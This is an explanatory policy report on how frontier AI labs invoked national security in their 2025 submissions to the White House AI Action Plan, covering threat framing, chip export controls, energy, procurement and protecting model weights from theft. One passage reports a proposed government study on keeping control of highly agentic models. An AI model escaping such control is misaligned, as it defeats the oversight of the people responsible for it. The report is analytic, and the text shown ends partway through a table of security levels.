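# How Frontier AI Labs Use National Security in Their Policy Advocacy

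## What did the US government ask AI companies in 2025, and what could they ask for in return?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind. Since early 2025, all three have told the US government that advanced AI is a matter of national security, and each has based policy requests on that claim. National-security framing means presenting a request as necessary to protect the country from foreign rivals, attack or weapons misuse. OpenAI and Google have used it to argue against state AI laws, while Anthropic has used it to argue for tighter limits on the chips that China can buy and for giving the government the ability to test AI models, including Anthropic's.

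Many of these requests first appeared side by side in a consultation that the Trump administration held in February and March 2025.

### From the January order to the July plan

Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and on the same day revoked Executive Order 14110, under which Joe Biden had required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to have the agencies suspend, revise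 or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The three advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan for achieving it, so national security was among the plan's goals, and a national security official among its drafters, before any company had submitted its views.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public which policy actions should have the highest priority. Its notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), came out on February 6 with a deadline of March 15. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy, open-source models, cybersecurity, copyright and other intellectual property, procurement, export controls, and national security and defense. Companies could choose among these, but the plan's purpose was already fixed.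 It would enhance American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. In its press release, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the White House again spoke of securing American AI dominance.

Each respondent could send OSTP one submission of at most 15 pages. It had to state that it was approved for public release, that it contained no confidential or business-proprietary information, and that the government could reuse its contents without attribution. Replying was voluntary, and OSTP promised nothing in exchange. Under the notice, a reply was not an offer that the government could accept to form a contract.

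Anthropic replied on March 6, and OpenAI and Google replied on March 13. (The White House described a seven-week comment period, but the dates in the notice give a little over five.) The government published the responses in April. The official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, has 10,068 after duplicates were removed. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from a professional association for privacy specialists, counts some 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organizations, and more than 9,000 from individuals.

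The administration released the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 181 days after the order. It contains over 90 federal actions, according to Steakin's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration described a race for global dominance in AI and compared it to the space race. Among other measures, the administration recommended helping AI developers guard against hackers and insiders, enforcing chip export controls more strictly, and steering some federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

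As IAPP pointed out, an OSTP plan like this one is advisory and has no direct authority even over federal agencies. The White House released three executive orders alongside it that do bind the agencies, covering "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers, and AI exports. In December 2025, Trump built on the January order with another, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

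The comments did not shape the plan in proportion to their number. Nearly all of the individuals who commented were worried about copyright, according to IAPP, and the plan does not mention it. The administration also left out privacy legislation and guardrails on high-risk uses, both common requests from organizations, and went further than most commenters on chip manufacturing, export controls and the military's role. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own response. It may well be right about the overlap, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence, because hundreds of organizations sent in proposals, some of them very similar, and the government had reserved the right to use them without attribution.

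### Weights, controls and clearances

Understanding the labs' requests requires a few terms, starting with model weights. An AI model of the kind these companies sell consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fairly ordinary software that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights over months, on many thousands of specialized chips, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

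Someone who steals a model's weights has a working copy of the model. The thief avoids the cost of training, can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The owner cannot switch the copy off. The thief does not, however, get the staff or know-how to build the next model. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, as Meta has with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek has with R1, the model that alarmed US policymakers in January 2025.

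Export controls are legal limits on sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or people. An exporter of a listed item needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security unless an exemption applies. For AI, the main listed goods are advanced chips. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to these chips and extended controls to certain model weights. When the labs wrote to OSTP two months later, the rule's future was undecided. Anthropic (2025) explained in its submission that chip controls and the protection of weights are connected, because a country that cannot buy the chips to train a frontier model can still steal the weights of a trained one.

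Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The president cannot impose it alone. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a footnote to its request that preemption of state laws "will require an act of Congress."

Classification is the government's legal power to restrict information to people with a security clearance. It mostly applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it may not cover a private lab's own research. A company that decides for itself not to publish a finding or release a model is engaged in voluntary withholding. It is state-imposed secrecy if a government order or binding condition stops the company, though the two look the same to the public.

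A facility clearance allows a company, rather than an individual, to handle classified information. A lab needs one, for example, to train or adapt a model on classified data for an intelligence agency. OpenAI told OSTP that getting one can take a year or longer, which is a long time in a field where a model can be out of date in months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in March its survival was in doubt. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve it, while OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact between AI companies and the federal government. In the July plan, the administration kept it under its new name and gave it many jobs, including evaluating frontier models for the risk that they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological,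 nuclear and other weapons. CAISI is to do this "in partnership with" the developers, but the plan doesn't require labs to hand over their models.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, is much older and larger than CAISI. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes, and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It also belongs to the Intelligence Community, the group of US spy agencies with which Anthropic asked for regular contact. It matters which of the two a lab is dealing with, because CAISI can publish its evaluations, while most of what the NSA does is classified.

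### Four kinds of request

A company that accepts the premise "AI is a national-security matter" can draw at least four kinds of request from it.

- Help from the state. Labs can ask for intelligence about hackers, for faster clearances, or for power plants and government contracts. OpenAI, for instance, asked the government to speed up facility clearances for labs "committed to supporting national security."
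- Limits on foreign rivals. Anthropic asked for export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China and that the rules of the time did not cover.
- Relief from rules at home. Google (2025), in its submission to OSTP, asked the administration to support preemption of state laws on frontier models, in favor of a national framework "focused on protecting national security."
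- Limits on the labs themselves. Anthropic wrote that if evidence shows AI systems to pose critical national-security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them.

These requests differ mostly in who bears the burden. Taxpayers pay for government help. Limits on foreign rivals burden those rivals and the American companies that want to sell to them, which can include a lab's own parent company. Google, for example, sells cloud computing abroad and complained that the Diffusion Rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Relief from state laws places no burden on the labs, but residents of those states lose whatever protection the laws would have given them. Only limits on the labs themselves fall mainly on the company asking for them.

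One proposal can combine several kinds of request. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share what they learn about AI risks and give the government access to their technology. In return, they would receive classified threat intelligence, protection for the information they share, easier paths to government contracts, and liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI openly presented this as an exchange, though OSTP had not offered one.

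### What a submission is evidence of

These documents are lobbying. Three competitors used the word "dominance" within a week, which reflects the readers they were addressing more than the companies themselves. OpenAI quoted the policy sentence of Trump's order at the top of its letter, omitting "AI" from "global AI dominance." Google welcomed the same goal in its second paragraph, and Anthropic wrote in its first line of strengthening "America's dominance and leadership."

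Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column published days after the deadline, observed that the companies had nearly stopped using the word "safety" after Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing" about it in Paris. It compared Anthropic's talk of national security to the peanut butter a dog owner uses to hide a pill, with AI risk as the pill. The columnist discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic. The column also counts one use of "safety" by OpenAI, which used it at least three times, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute, but the broader observation holds up. If the column is right about Anthropic, a national security framing can hide a company's beliefs as well as express them, and a topic's absence from a submission is weak evidence of whether the company cares about it.

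The column also says that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before most people had heard of DeepSeek. OpenAI's letter partly supports this. It says the company's proposals derive from its *Economic Blueprint* or, in the case of copyright, update it. OpenAI first published that document a week before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have been the original reason for the requests. They could still be sincere, since a new threat can strengthen an old argument. Worry about China's progress also extended beyond the labs. Just Security, a law and policy site, found it in nearly all the submissions it compared from companies, think tanks and trade groups.

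The ban on confidential information also kept a lab from describing a break-in it wanted to keep quiet or a weakness in its own defenses. The fifteen-page limit left little room for twenty topics, and Google told OSTP that it would send its detailed analysis of the Diffusion Rule separately, by a later deadline. A submission therefore shows only what a company chose to request publicly from this administration that month, not everything the company believed or what its executives were asking for in private meetings.

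The submissions are still useful, because the labs answered the same question for the same readers within eight days of each other. Flattery of the administration should affect all three about equally, so their differences probably reflect something else, such as a difference in business or in conviction. The requests that went against the political mood deserve the most weight. Anthropic's sentence about required testing is the clearest case, since it went to an administration that had just revoked an order that included reporting duties. Even that sentence should be read with caution, because it is conditional on evidence that the government did not yet have the means to gather. A large lab also may not mind a rule that it can afford to follow and a smaller competitor can't. This is the worry behind the term regulatory capture, which means that rules are shaped to serve the companies they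 govern.

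## How did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe the threat?

All three labs told OSTP that the United States leads the world in AI and must protect that lead, but they described different threats. OpenAI feared that China's ruling party would set the rules for everyone else's AI. Anthropic worried more about the misuse of very capable models, whoever built them. Google mostly warned about power shortages and bad regulation.

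### OpenAI and the Chinese Communist Party

OpenAI's submission opens with a letter from Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. The argument that Lehane (2025) made runs roughly like this:

1. American companies are approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and it will bring prosperity and freedom.
2. AI carries the politics of the country that builds it, so America's "democratic AI" is competing with the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).
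3. The CCP is determined to overtake the United States by 2030.
4. The American lead "is not wide and is narrowing," as DeepSeek's R1 model shows.
5. The government should therefore remove whatever slows American labs down and help them win customers abroad.

Without the claim about politics, a Chinese company that overtook OpenAI would be a commercial problem but not obviously a threat to anyone's freedom. OpenAI said little to support the claim. Its principles of democratic AI are a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct their tools, and a bar on governments using AI to control citizens or coerce other states. These principles describe a society more than a model, and someone in the United States could run DeepSeek's R1 without violating any of them.

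The case against DeepSeek itself was more concrete. Lehane argued that the CCP could compel the company to manipulate its models, which would make them dangerous in critical infrastructure, and that Chinese law requires it to comply with demands for user data. Manipulation is a concern for any copy of R1, but the data risk is limited to people who use DeepSeek's own service, since a company that runs the published weights on its own computers need not send DeepSeek anything. OpenAI also noted that DeepSeek's models are more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property, and took this as a sign of how the CCP views American property rights, though weak safety training seems a simpler explanation.

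OpenAI conceded that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but valued it as a gauge of the competition. A single release can show that the lead is narrow, but OpenAI would have needed at least one more measurement to show that it is narrowing. OpenAI also gave no source for the 2030 date. It probably had in mind China's 2017 national AI plan, which set 2030 as the target for becoming the world's main center of AI innovation. The plan is evidence of China's ambition, but OpenAI didn't estimate when China would actually catch up.

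OpenAI connected this threat to its requests by listing four strategic advantages it said China had. Two concern China itself. As an authoritarian state, it can quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money, and it can push its AI on countries that want its infrastructure funds. The other two are laws in the United States and allied countries, specifically state AI bills and copyright rules that do not clearly protect AI training. By counting these laws as Chinese advantages, OpenAI presented its complaints about domestic law as a matter of foreign policy.

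### Anthropic and the capabilities of the models

Anthropic (2025) began from a forecast about the technology:

1. "Powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027.
2. Such systems could help people to develop biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks.
3. They will be prime targets for theft, especially by countries that cannot buy the chips to train their own.
4. The government does not yet have the means to judge what a given model can do.
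5. It should therefore build that capacity, tighten chip controls and help the labs to secure their models.

Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. It compared such a system to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

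The most striking evidence Anthropic gave OSTP was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in internal tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes. Such a warning can also serve as advertising, because it implies that the model is highly capable. Still, neither OpenAI nor Google told OSTP anything comparable about its own models.

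Anthropic's submission describes China as a builder of dual-use AI and a destination for smuggled chips. Anthropic used DeepSeek's R1 differently from OpenAI, to warn about later models. When its staff asked R1 about making biological weapons, the model answered most of their questions, even when the questioner was clearly malicious. In the same paragraph, Anthropic acknowledged that R1 had no direct capabilities that mattered for national security. The test therefore measured R1's willingness to help, not its ability, and Anthropic reported neither the number of questions nor how other models did on them. Its concern was that an equally willing but more capable model could be on the open internet before any official had examined it. That is a sound reason to test models from any country.

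### Google and the cost of caution

Google argues that America leads in AI but that its lead "is not assured," and that policy will determine the outcome of a "global AI competition." It says policymakers have given "disproportionate attention to the risks" and have often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do to innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership. It therefore wants them to expand the power supply, fund research, preempt state laws on frontier models, and press foreign governments to drop rules that hold American companies back.

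Google named China in only one passage, about patents. It reported that US patent grants to China had grown by over 30 percent in a year, and warned that foreign holders could use wrongly granted patents to obstruct American AI companies and expose sensitive technical information in court. Google did not mention DeepSeek, and the summary on its blog did not mention China. It criticized foreign governments at length only for how they regulate, including the European Union, whose disclosure plans it considered too broad.

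Google did not deny that frontier models could be dangerous, and it wanted the government to maintain an ability to evaluate whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it proposed that the evaluations be voluntary and that other countries accept the results, so that a company could test a model at home and sell it abroad without testing it again.

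| | Named adversary | Main danger | Expected timing | Part given to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | The CCP | Authoritarian AI prevails worldwide | CCP aims to lead by 2030; no date for AGI | Remove obstacles, promote American AI abroad, buy it, share threat intelligence |
| Anthropic | China and "other adversaries" | Model theft, biological weapons, cyberattack | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Test models, tighten chip controls, help secure labs, buy AI, track its economic effects |
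| Google | None in general; China on patents | Energy shortages and regulation erode the US lead | None given | Speed up permits, fund research, preempt state laws, offer voluntary evaluations, buy AI |

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also replied to OSTP, and *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes all three. Microsoft named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as adversaries, and wanted US defense and intelligence agencies to adopt American AI models. Amazon called for sustained investment in AI infrastructure for "government-specific and classified environments." Each company also used its reply to promote its own classified cloud services, which could meet the need it described. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not among the 45 respondents whose submissions Carvão and colleagues read in depth.

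Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, argued that export controls on open models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer, which quoted this argument, pointed out that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta had also connected open models with national security before R1. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced for Meta that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and wrote of a "global race for AI leadership."

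OpenAI used R1 to argue for lighter regulation, Anthropic for government testing, and Meta for unrestricted open models. All three conclusions could be right, but R1 does little to confirm any of them because each company used it to support a position it already held.

### From the threat to power plants and purchasing

The security premise also supported requests that have little to do with weapons or espionage, the largest of which was for electricity. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. According to a figure OpenAI later gave OSTP, the United States added 51 gigawatts of capacity for all purposes in 2024.

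Anthropic listed its energy request under prosperity but also defended it on security grounds. It argued that if the United States ran short of electricity, American developers might train models or store weights in countries with cheap energy, some of them authoritarian, where a foreign power could steal the models or use them as leverage. This is a better argument than a general appeal to competition because Anthropic specified what would go wrong. But it did not mention that the government could forbid labs to keep their most valuable weights in such countries, which would be cheaper.

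OpenAI went further and proposed special economic zones for AI, where new power plants could skip some of the reviews that the National Environmental Policy Act requires before federal agencies approve a project. One route would be "a national security waiver given the global competition for AI leadership." OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to give data centers priority for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. Lehane justified the push for infrastructure by warning that investors' money would otherwise flow to projects backed by the CCP. But America also competes with China in steel, ships and batteries, so if competition were enough to justify skipping an environmental review, few large industrial projects would need one.

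Google also wanted faster permits and more transmission lines, citing projections that data centers' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Its main argument was economic growth. Amazon asked for quicker approval of nuclear projects to keep the country competitive, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Companies can evidently argue for more electricity without invoking national security, though invoking it helps when they want an exemption from a law.

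The labs used similar reasoning about government purchasing. OpenAI complained that FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud software for federal use, takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial approval. It suggested temporary waivers that would get new AI tools to agencies about a year earlier. It also argued that China was pursuing ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military. Anthropic proposed that the government identify every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and use AI to help with that work. Its examples included tax processing and Social Security backlogs.

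Google used the national security argument against other American vendors. It told OSTP that many of the legacy technologies in government systems pose "an unacceptable national security risk" and cost taxpayers more, and it recommended open competition and the use of several cloud providers. Google sells cloud services that would compete for that business. The labs would profit from faster purchasing at any agency, but its connection to security is obvious at an intelligence agency and much weaker at a tax office, where they would have done better to argue from efficiency alone.

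### What researchers found in the comments

Carvão and colleagues have made the most detailed analysis of all 10,068 comments. They used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the comments by type of sender and by outlook, giving each comment up to two outlooks. They first compared its labels with those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the labels matched in about 99 percent of cases for sender and about 85 percent for outlook. After discarding 485 comments as vague or off topic, they had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

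Carvão and colleagues instructed Gemini to apply one of the six outlooks, "National Security Hawk," to any comment that emphasized American AI leadership in the context of international competition, including talk of a global race. But OSTP had asked respondents how to enhance American dominance, so a company could get the label by repeating the language of the question. The labels are therefore better evidence of the words companies used than of what they believed.

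Carvão and colleagues' close reading is more informative. They placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the "accelerationists," who want speed and little regulation, and Anthropic among both the safety advocates and the security hawks. Their classification fits the submissions, but they quoted Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime," when Anthropic wrote only that it could "significantly harm" the regime.

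*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the final AI Action Plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gives less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. Trump's order of January 2025 had already described AI in terms of security, so this finding doesn't show that companies persuaded the administration to think that way.

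Businesses also tend to support their claims with less evidence than other commenters do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. A small cluster of organizations accounted for over half of the self-citations. The labs' submissions fit this pattern. Five of Anthropic's seven footnotes cite its own publications or its chief executive's essay. None of OpenAI's five footnotes concerns China, although OpenAI did link to Cisco's evaluation of DeepSeek.

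### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Legal and policy scholars have paid more attention to the labs' rhetoric than to the sources the labs cite. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the labs' submissions as proof of how thoroughly the industry had adopted the national-security framing. That is right about OpenAI and Anthropic but less convincing about Google, because any company that wants lighter regulation could have written its sentence about a "global AI competition".

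A more serious criticism is that the labs partly invented the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a statement that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one. According to the statement, almost all of the story's promoters are Westerners, many of whom stand to gain from investment or permissive regulation, and the story doesn't match how China frames its own AI development. The statement also describes the real race to AGI as mostly among American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it "may feel compelled to do so" if the narrative takes hold.

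Meta's Joel Kaplan gave the opposing view in Axios' *Inside the AI race*. "This is a real race," he said, and predicted that China would invest a trillion dollars by 2030. His word is weak evidence because he is a lobbyist and Meta paid for the interview. *The three main doctrines* gives better evidence by listing signs of a Chinese state effort, including a Bank of China investment program of one trillion yuan (roughly 140 billion dollars) and reported advice to Chinese AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States. It also quotes an account in which every private conversation with senior Biden officials, who had no AI products to sell, "came back to China."

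The two sides are partly arguing about different things. R1 and state funding show that China has a strong AI industry and wants a stronger one, but not that Beijing is racing to build AGI in order to dominate the world, as OpenAI's letter suggests. American talk could plausibly make China race harder. The submissions are public, and in its own, OpenAI proposed denying China "democratic AI systems" and coordinating global bans on Huawei's chips. A Chinese planner who read that would have good reason to spend more on domestic chips and models. But these works don't measure the effect, and a planner would probably respond more to actual export controls than to a company's letter.

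Both claims may well be true, in which case a real rivalry is getting worse because of how people describe it. Even then, the rivalry would justify a request only if there were reason to think the request would widen the American lead over China, and not just one American company's lead over another.

### How the language changed

Companies used this rhetoric before DeepSeek and before Trump's return. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme of "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. It finds a version of this belief in the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who tied American values to small business. But in those years OpenAI was also "loudly calling for AI legislation," according to *American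 AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). By 2025, it was asking for a voluntary framework instead.

By October 2025, OpenAI had shifted its comparison with China from AI models to electricity. Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP again that month about an "electron gap", saying that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. OpenAI now wanted the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year, about twice its recent pace. It kept the 2030 deadline, but the covering letter mentioned neither DeepSeek nor democratic AI. Generating capacity is easier to verify than a lead in AI models, but the figures cover power for every use and are limited evidence about AI on their own. The new comparison also suited OpenAI's business plans, since the company had committed to 10 gigawatts of data centers and wanted tax credits for building them.

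By August 2026, Microsoft was describing AI leadership less as a race between single models. In an open letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) argued that the country's success would be determined by a strong, open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector, "not by one frontier AI model." This position suits Microsoft's business, which includes selling many developers' models through its cloud.

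By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all spoken in favor of slowing frontier development, and Anthropic's was asking for binding rules. Anthropic's position had changed the least, since it had already told OSTP that the government should require testing if the evidence called for it. Google's had changed more, since it had complained that risks got too much attention. OpenAI's new position is the hardest to reconcile with its old one, because it told the government in March 2025 that China was close behind and catching up. If that was right, an American slowdown is dangerous unless China slows down too.

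## What help did the labs ask for in protecting their models from theft?

Anthropic made the most detailed case to OSTP for protecting American models from theft and listed the most ways the government could help. OpenAI and Google asked for some of the same help in less detail. Most of the requests would have demanded more of the government than of the labs, and few would have required a lab to improve its own security.

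### Does one stolen model undo the chip controls?

Anthropic linked model theft to U.S. export controls on chips. The United States stops China from buying the most advanced chips, so Chinese developers have less computing power to train models. A finished model's weights are the product of the computing power used to train it, so whoever steals them gets the benefit of chips they could not legally buy. Anthropic told OSTP that this doubles the models' appeal to thieves. It concluded that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could do significant harm to the whole system of export controls.

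The argument about chips extends to model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would need only enough chips to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, which the weights might reveal.

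The claim that one theft would defeat the export controls is much weaker, partly because running a model at scale also takes a lot of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank with no model of its own to protect, said in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) that AI companies devote 60 to 80 percent of their computing power to deployment. A small team of hackers or weapons scientists could use a stolen model on few chips, and export controls would hardly slow them down. But a country that wanted to give the model to millions of workers would still be short of chips. Anthropic relied on the same fact in July 2025, when it opposed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, arguing that a model's capability grows with the computing power available while it runs and that China had a "major shortage of AI chips." If that is right, the controls would keep most of their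 effect on deployment after a theft.

Stolen models also become outdated. Lehane told OSTP that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a thief still running the stolen model a year later would pay around ten times what the owner would pay for the same capability from a newer model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a thief who kept up with the field's methods could train a model as capable as the stolen one two years later with an eighth of the original computing power.

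*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage." Years seems too high an estimate for the theft of a single set of weights. IAPS estimated in March 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American systems, so stealing one of them would have advanced DeepSeek by roughly six months.

The advantage from stealing a model could last longer once AI systems do most AI research, because the thief could use the stolen model to develop its successor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a lab close to fully automated research as the main case for the strictest security. Even with such a model, the thief would need chips to run experiments, so export controls would still matter.

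Rivals can also catch up without stealing weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, which an ordinary customer can collect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, though limits on how much each customer can query may help. Training methods can leak as well. Unlike stolen weights, which are useful at once, a stolen method is of little use without the chips to apply it, but it stays useful for several generations of models.

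Anthropic's argument therefore holds best for dangerous uses that need few chips, and for the first months after a theft. It is a good reason to protect weights, but it gives little reason to think that one theft would make export controls pointless.

### What each lab requested

Anthropic made eight requests under the heading of lab security. It asked for classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the Intelligence Community, similar to the centers that critical infrastructure operators use to share warnings about attacks. The channels would carry intelligence about hackers and reports of people misusing models. Because much of this material is secret, Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry.

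It also wanted two technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. One would cover the cyber and physical security of the computing clusters that train and run models. The other would cover confidential computing, a technique that keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so someone who breaks into the host machine still can't read the weights. The second request has good support among experts. RAND interviewed 32 of them, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

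Another request was for purchasing rules that reward security in systems sold to the government. Anthropic also proposed that the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) study the "advanced security requirements that may become appropriate" for highly agentic models, which act on their own over long tasks. The study would cover keeping control of such models as well as protecting them. Anthropic was thus presenting loss of control, a classic AI safety worry, to the government as a security matter.

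The last two requests would do little to prevent theft. Anthropic wanted labs to work with American and allied intelligence agencies to monitor adversaries' capabilities, and those agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority. It said this would give strategic warning and support export controls, which is plausible. The labs would probably also learn a good deal about their foreign competitors.

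Lehane also asked for classified threat intelligence, including on economic espionage by China, as a benefit of OpenAI's proposed voluntary partnership. OpenAI's request for faster facility clearances had more to do with selling custom models to national security agencies than with defending against spies. A clearance could still help with security indirectly, because a cleared company can receive secret warnings on its own premises.

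OpenAI was most specific about model weights in its chapter on export controls. It suggested that American data centers in friendly countries could be required to secure the weights and vet their personnel. But it wanted any controls on the weights to still allow American models to be sold abroad.

In two sentences on the subject, Google proposed joint research with the government on data center security, chip security and confidential computing, and "expanded threat sharing with industry" to disrupt attacks on AI and attackers who use it. Google may have felt less need for help than a young company because it has run large data centers for decades, though it did not say so in its submission.

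The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the large developers fund, made no specific request about theft in its *FMF Response* (2025), though the document mentions a program of work on securing frontier models. The Forum asked the government to fund the science of measuring AI risks, support voluntary testing, and share information across the national security agencies. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A joint request to secure model weights would have been awkward for Meta, which publishes its own, and this may be why the Forum kept to topics on which all six could agree.

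IAPS went further than any of the labs. It asked for NIST standards strong enough to stop state hackers. It also asked the government to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping to protect it. Its support suggests that Anthropic's requests were reasonable and not just convenient for Anthropic.

| Request | Who asked | Who would mainly pay | Would it bind the labs? |
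|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Anthropic; Lehane, for OpenAI; Google | Taxpayers | No, apart from secrecy rules for classified material |
| Faster clearances | Anthropic, for people; Lehane, for facilities | Taxpayers for vetting, labs for secure premises | Only labs that choose to apply |
| NIST security standards | Anthropic | Taxpayers to write them, labs to follow them | Not unless a law or contract requires them |
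| Joint security research | Google | Government and industry together | No |
| Purchasing rules that reward security | Anthropic | Labs at first, then agencies through higher prices | Yes, if they sell to the government |
| DOE/DNI study | Anthropic | Taxpayers | No, but it could lead to requirements |
| Security rules for data centers abroad | Lehane, for OpenAI | Data center operators | Yes, for operations in those countries |

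There is a decent case for spending public money on protecting models. Only the government has the intelligence and can grant the clearances. And if someone uses a stolen model to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on people other than the lab's shareholders, so a lab that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. But that is at least as good a reason to legally require labs to protect their models as it is to subsidize them. Anthropic told OSTP that it was one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country, so it could presumably have paid for much of this protection itself. It did not ask for a minimum level of security that every frontier lab would have to meet. It wanted the government to require testing if the evidence justified it, but that testing would cover what models can do, not how well labs guard them.

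### What it takes to keep out a capable state

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is trying to break in. RAND defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | What it costs in speed and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products | Very little |
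| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, reviews of suppliers | Some effort, and strict rules for remote work |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, software that prevents copying, sweeps for hidden devices | Researchers lose direct access to the weights, and sensitive work needs several approvals |
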